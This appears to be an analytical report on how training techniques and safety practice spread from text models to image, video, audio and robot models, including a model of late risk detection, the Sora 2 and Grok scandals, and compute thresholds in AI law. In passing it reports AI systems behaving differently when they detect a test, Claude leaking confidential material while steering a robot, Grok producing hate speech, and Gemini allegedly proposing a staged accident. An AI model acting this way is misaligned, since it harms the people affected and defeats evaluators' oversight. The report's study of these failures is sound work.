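Some of these arrival dates could change. *AlignDPO* cites SpeechAlign, a paper on preference training for speech that came out slightly earlier in April 2024 than Majumder and colleagues' work on sound effects. The lag is 11 months whichever counts as the first in sound. For images, Liu, He and Li call *Flow-GRPO* the first successful use of GRPO in visual generation, but other teams were training token-based image generators with GRPO at about the same time, so it was first by a few weeks at most.

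The robot date for DPO is much less certain. It comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a VLA model in November 2024. *Contrastive Preference Learning* had already trained policies for sequences of decisions directly on preferences in October 2023. Its method is related to DPO but not the same, and counting it would cut the robot lag from 18 months to 5. The measured lag can therefore depend more on the definition used than on which technique is being measured.

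The table also has survivorship bias, because it contains only techniques that spread. A method that worked in text but that nobody tried on images has no arrival date, so it can't raise the average lag. RVPO, which penalises an output for uneven scores, had results only for text models when its developers published it. If nobody adapts it to other modalities, it will never appear in a table like this one. The lags therefore show how long successful techniques took to spread, but not how likely a new technique is to spread at all.

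Some techniques also spread to text from elsewhere, as RLHF, the drift penalty and Google's SynthID watermark did. Noise removal, the standard method for generating images, now has a text counterpart in LLaDA, which uses masked words instead of noise.

Text models of this kind also show that a new mechanism can delay a technique as much as a new modality can. The first reinforcement-learning methods for them appeared in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek-R1 and in the same month as GRPO for speech.

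### What citation records add

Because this comparison covers only three techniques, larger collections of papers offer a useful check. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach 25 fell from about 1,150 days to about 700, with most of the fall between 2010 and 2019. The researchers attribute the fall to the habit of posting papers and code online before a conference.

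The true fall is probably smaller, because the study leaves out slow recent papers but includes slow old ones. For example, a paper from January 2024 that needed 1,000 days to reach 25 citations would get there only in September 2026, after the study came out. This bias can't explain all of the fall, since papers from the early 2010s had ten years or more to collect their citations.

Posting papers online before formal publication also distorts the measurement, because the count starts at publication. One of the fastest papers in the study, on an image-recognition network called CSWin Transformer, has a recorded time of one day, presumably because other researchers were already citing the online version. Early posting may therefore account for part of the measured acceleration.

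In *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020) used software to find the names of methods and datasets in 122,446 papers from 2005 to 2019. For each year's new methods, they calculated the average number of datasets researchers had applied a method to by the end of the second year after its publication. That average rose over the period. It comes closer to measuring a technique lag than a citation count does, though many of the datasets were of the same modality.

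Yao and colleagues also found that datasets generally took at least two years to come into wide use. COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, appeared in 2014 and became one of the most used datasets in 2016. Safety benchmarks are datasets too, so a gap of about two years between a benchmark's publication and its routine use would not be unusual.

Citation can get faster without ideas crossing every boundary more easily. Li and colleagues compared the number of citations between fields with the number expected if papers cited each other at random. Computer vision became more inward-looking, with its papers citing other vision papers 4.1 times as often as expected at the start of the period and 6.2 times as often at the end. But vision and language both drew more on general machine learning for methods. Over the same years, vision papers' citations of general machine-learning papers rose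 from 0.8 to 1.3 times the expected number, and language papers' citations of them rose from 0.6 to 1.1 times.

*Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (Cunningham and Greene, 2024) found isolated groups of papers in explainable AI, the study of why models give the outputs they do, and surprisingly few citations between some closely related topics. Safety research on audio models and on robots could have the same problem, and someone who builds a test for one may never read about a fault already found in the other.

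### The same count for safety

A safety lag is the date of the safety work minus the date of the technique or capability, so a negative number means the safety work came first. The table below dates both by their first papers.

| Technique in its new modality | Matching safety work | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for images, November 2023 | Yang and colleagues' safer images, November 2023 | 0 |
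| DPO for images, November 2023 | SafetyDPO, December 2024 | +13 |
| Reward training for video, December 2023 | T2VSafetyBench, July 2024 | +7 |
| DPO for video, by January 2025 | T2VSafetyBench, July 2024 | about −6 |
| GRPO for video, May 2025 | T2VSafetyBench, July 2024 | −10 |
| DPO for robots, November 2024 | SafeVLA and ASIMOV, March 2025 | +4 |
| GRPO for robots, June 2025 | SafeVLA and ASIMOV, March 2025 | −3 |
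| GRPO for voice cloning, April 2025 | A standard test for imitating real people's voices | Over 19, still open |

Judging by first papers, safety work does not always come later. T2VSafetyBench came out before DPO and GRPO reached video generators, and SafeVLA came out before most of the work on GRPO for robots. These negative lags don't show foresight, because T2VSafetyBench tests a generator's videos regardless of how the generator was trained, so it already applied to the new training methods when they arrived. A general test like this can precede a technique and still lag the capability it measures, since people could generate video well before T2VSafetyBench came out in July 2024.

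Safety techniques spread from text to other modalities at roughly the same pace as other techniques. Llama Guard came out in December 2023. Guards for conversations with pictures followed after 11 months, for video after 12, and for text, pictures, video and sound together after 24. Safe RLHF, which limits harm while training for helpfulness, took 17 months to reach models that read images, and SafeVLA applied a similar limit to robots in the same month. These lags overlap with the 6 to 20 months that DPO took to spread.

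The lag is much clearer in what benchmarks cover. Rauh and colleagues' survey found none for generated video. By August 2026 there were at least eight, but there was still no standard test for imitation of real people's voices.

A valid safety test takes even longer to appear than a first one. T2VSafetyBench did not cover sound. Multi2AV-Safety, which evaluates picture and sound together, came 25 months later and still depended on human judges.

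In released models, too, training techniques often arrive clearly before safety practice. GRPO went from its first video paper in May 2025 to an openly released generator, LongCat-Video, in five months. In August 2026, the three open video generators that Jiang and colleagues tested still produced harmful videos for most of the harmful requests. Commercial image generators are an exception, since Google was already watermarking some generated pictures in August 2023. The lag is therefore long in the models people can download, even though it is short or absent when safety is dated by first papers.

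### A model of late detection

A test can exist and still detect a risk too late. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how this happens when evaluators can't afford the hardest tasks. The model doesn't cover modalities, but its logic applies to any test whose difficult cases are expensive.

It has three inputs:

1. Ability: the chance that an AI system completes a task falls along an S-shaped curve as the task gets longer for a person. The length at which the chance is 50% doubles about every seven months, a trend taken from earlier measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.
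2. Cost: each doubling of the time a person would need roughly doubles the cost of testing an AI system on the task.
3. Budget: a full evaluation runs from tasks the system completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. Evaluators with less money drop the hardest tasks first.

Let $x$ be the difficulty of a task, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the seconds a person would need. If a full evaluation runs from difficulty $b$ to $u$, with $r$ tasks at each level, a budget $R$ lowers the upper end to

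$$u_{\text{new}}=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{R\ln 2}{r\,d}+2^{\,b/d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of levels it takes for the cost to double, which Bova estimates at about 1. Suppose a full evaluation runs from level 16 (about 18 hours of human time) to level 24 (about 194 days). Half the budget pays for levels 16 to 23, because the last level costs as much as all the others together. A tenth of the budget reaches level 20.7.

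The simulation then draws tasks from the affordable range, has the AI system attempt them, and repeats this at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. The danger threshold is level 20, about 12 days of human time. Bova compares two ways of deciding whether a system has crossed it. One fits the S-shaped curve to the results and takes the 50% point. The other adds up the success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, and resembles ordinary benchmark scoring.

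A small example shows why they differ. Suppose an evaluation has tasks at levels 18, 20 and 22, and a system exactly at the threshold completes them 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Its weighted score is 18 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.50 + 22 × 0.25 = 29, so evaluators set the alarm at 29. If they then drop the hardest task to save money, the same system scores 23.5. It must improve by about 1.3 doublings to reach 29 on the two remaining tasks, which takes about nine months at the assumed trend. The fitted curve has no such delay, because a system that completes the level-20 task half the time is at the threshold whether or not level 22 is tested.

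The full simulation had the same result. With the weighted score, tight budgets caused substantial delays and made it increasingly likely that evaluators would not detect the crossing before 2030. With the fitted curve, there was no delay, even under large budget cuts.

However, the simulation favours the fitted curve because the simulated systems follow exactly the kind of curve it assumes. A real system could be poor at easy tasks and suddenly good at a hard one, as Pika's video generator was unusually good at producing harmful sequences that the other generators couldn't. The simulation also starts with a finished test. For a new modality, the time needed to build one adds to any delay in detection.

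Most safety benchmarks for pictures, video and robots report a percentage and don't grade their tasks by difficulty, so nobody could fit such a curve to them. If their developers leave out expensive cases, such as long videos or real robot trials, a low score may only mean that the test didn't reach the dangerous range.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a leading developer shows that a new post-training method greatly improved its text model, and publishes enough detail for others to copy it. The method would be prominent from the start, as GRPO was after DeepSeek-R1. A "working use" in another modality means a published experiment in which a model trained with the method beats the same model without it, in a human comparison or on a score that wasn't the training reward.

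| Event | Central date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| First working use in generating images or sound | May 2027 | February 2027 to June 2028 |
| First working use in a robot model | August 2027 | March 2027 to December 2028 |
| First released image or video generator trained with it | October 2027 | April 2027 to December 2028 |
| First paper using it to make such a generator safer | February 2028 | April 2027 to June 2029 |

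The central date for first use in images and sound is based on a lag of five months, slightly longer than GRPO's lag after DeepSeek-R1. The release date is five months after first use, matching the gap between GRPO's first video paper and LongCat-Video. The safety date is nine months after first use, because SafetyDPO came 13 months after DPO reached images and SafeGRPO came about half a year after GRPO did. On these dates, people could download a generator trained with the method about four months before anyone published a way to use the method for safety.

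The ranges are judgements, and they are deliberately wider than the historical record. If past and future lags are independent and follow the same pattern, the chance that the next one falls between the smallest and largest of $n$ earlier lags is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With three earlier techniques, a forecaster who predicts that the next lag will fall between the shortest and longest known lags would be wrong half the time.

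A method should spread sooner if it has public code and a cheap model to try it on. It should also spread sooner if it succeeds with a model that takes audio or images as input but outputs text, which was the first step for GRPO and needed no new mathematics. The most informative sign is what the method requires of the model. A method that only changes how developers combine scores, such as RVPO, should spread quickly, because image and video developers already train with several scores at once. A method that depends on the exact probability of each token would first need a substitute for that probability in generators that work by removing noise, as DPO and GRPO did.

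The forecast is wrong if someone publishes a working use of the method for images or sound before February 2027. It is also wrong, this time because the spread was slower than predicted, if several leading text models use the method by mid-2027 but nobody has published such a use by the end of June 2028. One miss would prove little, since an 80% range should miss one time in five. Three or more misses across five such techniques would be strong evidence against the ranges, because correct ranges would miss that often only about 6% of the time.

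The dates are much less certain for a new method that few people have noticed. GRPO's breakthrough in text came 11 months after the method appeared, and RLHF's came after 30 months. Many methods never have a breakthrough, and survivorship bias makes it hard to tell how many.

### If AI speeds up AI research

All these lags come from a period when people did nearly all the research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic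 in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

OpenAI's agents help more with some research tasks than with others. According to company figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Adapting a technique to a new modality takes both kinds of work, since someone has to change the sampler as well as watch the training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, warns that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the amount of code written.

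How much AI shortens the technique lag depends on which part of the lag it shortens. GRPO took 15 months to reach image generators, 11 of them before DeepSeek-R1 and 4 after. If AI had halved only the last four, the total would have been 13 months, or 13% shorter. If AI agents had also read every new paper on language models and tried each method on an image generator, they might have cut the 11 months too. A sharp fall in the time before anyone tries a new method would therefore be a better sign of real change than faster coding.

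Safety work may not speed up as much as adaptation does. AI can write harmful test requests quickly, but human experts had to judge every video for Multi2AV-Safety, and robot trials are limited by the robot's speed. If adapting a technique took two months instead of four, but its safety test still took seven, the gap would grow from three months to five.

A constant lag would matter more if ability grew faster. If ability doubles every seven months, a test that arrives seven months late is used on systems one doubling ahead of those its developers had in mind. If ability doubled twice as fast, the same delay would put those systems two doublings ahead.

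### If one general model controls the robot too

Separate adaptation may become unnecessary for some uses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and promoted it mainly for work on computers. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm the following week and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Astra produced a good painting after five attempts.

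More systematic tests followed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general models control of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then tested it in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The practice didn't change the model's weights, so the tests didn't require running DPO or GRPO for the robot.

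Success rates on physical robots are rising quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots tried 16 tasks 30 times each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in this test before.

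Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in the company's index of robot ability, ahead of every dedicated robot model. By its measure, the best system improved more than ninefold in three months, after improving 2.4-fold in the year before. Any forecast from these figures depends heavily on the period chosen, since ninefold growth every three months would come to more than 6,500-fold in a year. Three months is a very short basis for a trend, and Playground sells evaluations, so it may have a commercial interest in the results.

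The technique lag in the table is not meaningful for models like these. A better training method for the language model could improve its control of a robot on the day of release, without a separate paper or a new formula. Forecasters would have to watch general model releases instead of robotics papers, and a new ability might appear before anyone had thought to test for it. Developers may have included robot data in training without saying so, in which case some adaptation took place but has no public date.

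Dedicated robot models may still keep a role. According to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, general models remain slow, expensive and weak at precise movements, and most participants at the robotics conference IROS 2026 expected general and dedicated models to divide the work. If a general model plans while a VLA model moves the arm, the table's lags for robots would still apply to movement but no longer to planning.

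Merging modalities could also shorten the safety lag. A general model that controls a robot by writing instructions may refuse a dangerous task because of what it learned from text, and limits on force and speed work whichever model controls the robot. Evaluators can also test for an ability before models have it. The same Chinese analysis describes how Anthropic's red team began having Claude control a robot dog in August 2025, and later a drone, to track when it could operate such machines by itself. The tests began 13 months before GPT-6 Astra came out. They measured ability, not harm, but they produced a dated series of results that can be used for forecasting, which voice cloning still lacks.

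## Why safety practice lags: the explanations tested

Safety research often reaches a new modality about as soon as the training techniques do. The clearest gap opens later, when developers release models. There are five common explanations for it:

- Harm is harder to score than quality.
- Test material can be illegal or dangerous to make.
- Safety researchers concentrated on text.
- Developers gain more from shipping than from testing.
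- Many models come from groups with no safety staff.

Two scandals, over OpenAI's Sora 2 and xAI's Grok, help distinguish these explanations because the public record shows what people knew before each release and how quickly the developer changed its approach. Both scandals are well documented only because something went wrong, so they can show why safeguards fail but not how often they fail.

### Sora 2's first three weeks

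OpenAI launched Sora 2, which generated video with matching sound, with an app for sharing the results. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, published on 30 September 2025, lists the use of people's likenesses without consent among the risks. The company had identified this risk well before then. Its *Sora System Card*, about the first version of the generator, also mentions misuse of likeness.

OpenAI announced substantial safeguards at launch. It said it did not support making videos of public figures from text. It blocked other real people unless they had opted in through "cameos", a feature that let users upload their own likeness and control its use. It also barred uploads of videos and of photorealistic pictures of people, and admitted only invited users. Requiring invitations did little to keep the launch small. *Sam Altman says Sora will add 'granular,' opt-in copyright controls* (Ha, 2025)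 reported that the app quickly rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts.

Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. changing his "I Have a Dream" speech and Michael Jackson stealing someone's chicken nuggets. According to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025), the daughter of the late actor Robin Williams begged people to stop sending her AI videos of him. Other users made videos of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. The actor Bryan Cranston also appeared in videos without his consent.

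| Subject | Rule at launch | Change | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Reportedly allowed unless the owner opted out | Promise of controls closer to opt-in | 3 |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | Allowed in practice | Depictions paused; estates can ask OpenAI to exclude a person | 16 |
| Living performers | Blocked without consent, but the block leaked | Stronger filters | 20 |

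Only the last row describes a safeguard that failed. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that Bryan Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA, which says OpenAI apologised. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that OpenAI called the videos of him "unintentional generations".

The rules on characters and dead celebrities look more like choices. Before the launch, OpenAI reportedly told studios they would have to opt out to keep their characters off Sora. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had spent a lot of time discussing the matter before launch (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*). On depictions of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI argued that there were free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but agreed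 that families should ultimately have control (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*).

An opt-out rule also shifts the work of finding misuse from the developer to the people depicted. SAG-AFTRA's national executive director said rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. The legal risk was also easy to see. Within days of the launch, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright.

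In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a narrower business focus and a shortage of computing power, so the closure is not evidence that safety concerns ended the product. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the last day for the app and website, and 24 September for developers' access. The wider dispute over deepfakes continued. Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that by 30 November 2026, more than 6,000 people had signed an open letter urging the British government to act on them.

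### Grok's photo editing

In late December 2025, the social network X gave users a button for editing posted pictures with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Within days, people were using it to sexualise photographs of women and, in some cases, children, and the results appeared publicly on X. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools in public replies to paying subscribers, which meant fewer people could misuse them but did not prohibit the misuse. On 14 January, X announced a block on editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, which applied to subscribers too.

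xAI lacked a reliable block on sexualised edits of real people. OpenAI had described this risk nine months earlier, when it released GPT-4o's image generator and restricted edits of children's pictures, so xAI did not need to discover the risk for itself.

Grok had also failed in text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how Grok praised Adolf Hitler and produced violent hate speech in July 2025, shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Text has more safety tests and safety researchers than any other modality, so a shortage of either is a poor explanation for that failure. The decision to relax the filters is a better explanation, and it makes a similar cause more plausible for the image failures.

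### Is harm harder to score than quality?

Developers can automatically score a picture's appeal or its match to a caption, but harm is harder to score because it often depends on context. If this difficulty causes the lag, we would expect developers to measure the harms that are visible in an output and neglect those that depend on consent, intent or truth.

The Sora 2 card largely fits that prediction. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts designed to draw out forbidden content and ran them through a version of the model trained only to be helpful. It graded the resulting videos, then measured how many harmful ones its filters blocked and how many harmless ones they let through.

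| Content | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

A reviewer can usually recognise these kinds of content by watching the video. The card has no figure for videos that show a real person in an invented but non-sexual scene, the kind that prompted the complaints about Cranston and King. OpenAI noted that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. Without a published rate, outsiders couldn't tell whether videos like those of Cranston got past the safeguards rarely or often.

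Stanford HAI gives a similar reason for the scarcity of safety results on public leaderboards. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool, for example, may not suit medical diagnosis.

However, quality was also hard to score at first. Automatic scores for the appeal of pictures and music exist because researchers collected hundreds of thousands of human choices. In Xu and colleagues' study, two people agreed on which of two pictures was better only about 65% of the time, while the three experts behind Multi2AV-Safety agreed on whether a video was harmful for 96% of the videos. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that automatic scores for quality exist partly because developers need them for training and have paid to build them.

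A developer can also choose a rule that requires less judgement. With GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices and used a classifier to stop the model from speaking in any other. According to the 2024 system card, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. It doesn't have to distinguish joke imitations from fraudulent ones. Sora's cameos applied the same idea to faces by recording who had consented. Such rules limit what a product can do, so the difficulty of judging harm matters most when a developer wants to allow more than a simple rule would.

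### Test material that is illegal or dangerous to make

Sexual images of children are the clearest case where testing itself is restricted. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, so researchers can't freely collect them or ask a generator to make them. The Sora 2 card describes special filters for this material and cooperation with the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but its table of results has no row for it. The legal limits are a plausible reason for the omission, though OpenAI doesn't give one.

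This explanation can't account for the other gaps, because testing for them doesn't require illegal material. Researchers could test imitation of real voices using recordings of consenting adults, which are cheap and legal, yet there is still no standard test. OpenAI could have checked whether Sora 2 blocked depictions of living actors by requesting harmless scenes with a few hundred of them and counting how many it generated. X could have tested Grok's editing of clothed adults with photographs of volunteers.

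For robots, the obstacle is physical danger. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, the founders of Convergent Robotics, point out that many unsafe scenes would be unethical to stage in the real world. Safety training also needs many examples of rare situations. HazardArena partly solved the staging problem by using a mannequin in place of a baby and disconnecting the power strip.

Simulation is another substitute, but Alt and colleagues predict that advanced robot models will recognise simulated scenes and behave differently in them, as some language models do when they detect a test. Generated video might eventually provide more realistic scenes, including failures that would be dangerous to stage. Mei and colleagues found that video models can already reduce the need for expensive trials on real robots, but the videos sometimes break the laws of physics, with objects vanishing or changing shape.

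Hardware costs affect all robotics research. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding document of the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, says that meaningful safety work usually needs a robot, simulation software and enough computing power to train models. Few university groups have all three, and those that do mostly work on making robots more capable. Their research shows that these costs are manageable with enough money and interest.

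### Where safety researchers went

Much of the AI safety field developed around language models. According to Alt and colleagues, most of the best alignment methods and evaluations assume that a model takes in language, and many also assume that it produces language. A monitor that reads a chatbot's answers has no comparable text to read when a robot outputs motor commands. If this focus on text explains the lag, the lag should be longest for robots, whose outputs are least like text.

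The funding figures support this explanation. PAISI calculated that by mid-2026 companies had raised more than $18.7 billion to build general-purpose robot models and humanoid robots, while dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero". PAISI itself started with a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, more than two years after investment in these models took off in late 2023.

The contrast is real but probably overstated. PAISI was asking for donations, so it had an interest in showing neglect. Its total includes World Labs, for which robotics is only one of several uses. PAISI may also have missed safety work inside the companies. If 1% of the money the companies raised went to safety, that would be $187 million.

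The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* reviewed more than 500 papers, which also points to more activity than the funding figure suggests. PAISI acknowledges decades of research on robot safety but says that nearly all of it concerns narrow machines with clear rules, such as a factory arm that must not hit anyone. Alt and colleagues write that most current work on intelligent robots addresses malfunctions and deliberate misuse. PAISI's claim of neglect is therefore much stronger for the judgement and goals of general-purpose robots than for robot safety as a whole.

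Recruitment helps keep the work divided this way. Young researchers who want to work on language-model safety can join programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors. PAISI found no equivalent for robots, so it planned a 12-week fellowship with access to physical machines.

A shortage of specialists doesn't explain why safety work is late when models are released. Video and robotics researchers published T2VSafetyBench and SafeVLA before GRPO reached their fields. The concentration on text has probably affected which dangers researchers test for more than when they start testing. At robotics conferences, for example, safety has usually meant avoiding collisions and limiting force, not judging whether a task is dangerous.

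### What developers gain from testing

Commercial incentives encourage some safety work. PAISI notes that robot models complete only about 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests, and that developers will have to fix ordinary failures because customers won't accept them. Developers have less commercial reason to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. If incentives drive the lag, we would expect developers to fix problems for their own users early and to deal with harm to others after complaints.

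Both scandals fit this explanation, because the people who made the videos and edited the photographs got what they asked for, while the harm fell on performers, bereaved families and the women in the pictures. OpenAI limited depictions of some of the dead only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The large talent agencies also opted their clients out. OpenAI and X both made important changes within about three weeks of coming under pressure. That speed suggests that technical difficulty was not the main obstacle, although quick changes aren't necessarily effective.

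OpenAI's release documents also contain evidence against a purely commercial explanation. The company published safety results for Sora 2 on the day it released the model's card, and its launch restrictions made the product less useful. It has also reused protections across modalities, much as researchers reuse training methods. The first Sora's safeguards drew on those for DALL·E, and Sora 2's drew on those for the first Sora and GPT-4o's image generator. In *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI says it made its rules stricter than those for still images because of video's realism, motion and sound, though it concedes that perfect protection for audio is difficult. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the card for a later image generator, identifies more convincing deepfakes as a new risk and describes safeguards added to those of the previous version.

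Google DeepMind released an upgraded version of the ASIMOV safety benchmark with its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models in September 2025. However, ASIMOV mainly tests whether a model recognises danger, not how a robot moves.

These documents suggest that large developers do test, but choose which results to publish. The AI Index shows the same selectivity for text models. For seven leading models, Stanford HAI checked which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsibility benchmarks the developers had reported.

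| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Safety and responsibility benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on capability benchmarks, but only 5 of 63 on safety and responsibility benchmarks. A shortage of tests can't explain the missing results, because all of these benchmarks already existed. OpenAI did not report a GPT-5.2 result even for MakeMePay, a benchmark from its own collection.

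An empty cell in the table doesn't mean that a developer did no testing. Stanford HAI notes that companies run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Developers may also have good reasons to replace older safety benchmarks, such as BBQ, a bias test from 2021, but capability tests age too, and developers have still kept a shared set of them. A good capability score attracts customers, while critics can use a safety score against the developer. Incentives are therefore the most likely reason for the difference, though the table alone can't prove it.

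Safety measures can also make a product worse. On IS-Bench, a test for robot models cited by Alt and colleagues, making a model reason about safety before acting made it safer but considerably less capable. SafeVLA improved both safety and success in simulation, so the trade-off isn't universal. But a developer who expects it has a reason to delay safety work.

### Small groups and open weights

Many of the papers that adapted training methods to new modalities came from small research teams trying to show that a method worked. Such a team may have nobody responsible for safety, and people who download its model can run it without filters. If this is the main cause of the lag, models from large companies and models offered only as a service should be much safer.

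Multi2AV-Safety supports part of this, since the three open video generators it tested produced harmful videos far more often than Seedance 2.0, a commercial service. But it tested only one commercial service, so the result can't separate the effect of open weights from other differences between the developers.

A lack of staff explains the lag less well than openness does. Meituan, which released LongCat-Video's weights, is one of China's largest internet companies. A large company may have a safety team and still publish weights without the filters it would put around its own service. Neither small teams nor open weights explain what happened with Sora 2 and Grok, because OpenAI and xAI controlled their own services and could change the filters at any time.

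The AI Index gives little sign that releasing a model's weights affects how much its developer reports about safety. The developers of the three open-weight models in its table (DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large) reported 1 of 27 possible safety and responsibility results. The developers of the four closed models reported 4 of 36, but three of those four results were for Claude Opus 4.5. The other three closed models also had 1 of 27. These numbers are too small for a precise comparison.

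### When a lag is reasonable

Some delay in extending safety practice to other modalities may be sensible if the most serious risks come from language and reasoning. Many animals see, smell or move better than people do, yet none threatens human control of the world. By this argument, a model that can plan, persuade and write code deserves more attention than one that draws pictures. PAISI accepts that today's leading AI systems could get people to act for them more easily than they could control a robot.

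PAISI also describes a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, which allegedly told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage unit at Miami International Airport. The man waited for a truck that never came, then went home. PAISI argues that a robot would have removed the need for a human accomplice. But the alleged plan came from a chatbot, so the case is also a reason to work on language models first.

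That work may not automatically protect people from robots. PAISI cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to the user, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. Developers therefore need to test the same model again when it controls a robot, though one demonstration can't show how common such failures are.

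The argument about grave risks is strongest as a guide to where scarce researchers should work. It doesn't justify releasing a photo editor without an effective block on sexualised edits, because such a block requires ordinary engineering and a decision to restrict the product.

Another defence is that developers can't test a system before it exists, and that some failures appear only when many people use it. Altman said that with Sora 2 released, "we can do more than just theorize". This defence is fair for the Cranston videos, since millions of attempts can reveal failures that a small group of testers would miss. It is much less convincing for copyrighted characters and dead celebrities, because OpenAI could have chosen a stricter rule before launch.

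Learning from use also works best when developers can correct mistakes quickly. OpenAI and X could change their filters on their own servers. Robots may run their models on board, partly because a lost connection or slow reply could be dangerous. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet could require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Permanent network connections would speed up these changes but create security and privacy risks. A three-week delay was already harmful with pictures and videos, and with robots it could also lead to injuries.

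## Governance: which rules reach which modality

Most laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) apply to models based on how much computation was used to train them. This suits language models, which have generally become more capable with more training. But it leaves out many models that generate speech, images or robot movements, which can do harm with far less training. Laws on synthetic media and machinery cover some of these.

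### Thresholds for the largest models

Lawmakers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

| Law | Training threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
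| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | Also risk evaluation, incident reports and security | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Similar to New York's, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

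The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, set the lowest threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. The Commission included language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it included image and video generators because they can produce a wide range of content.

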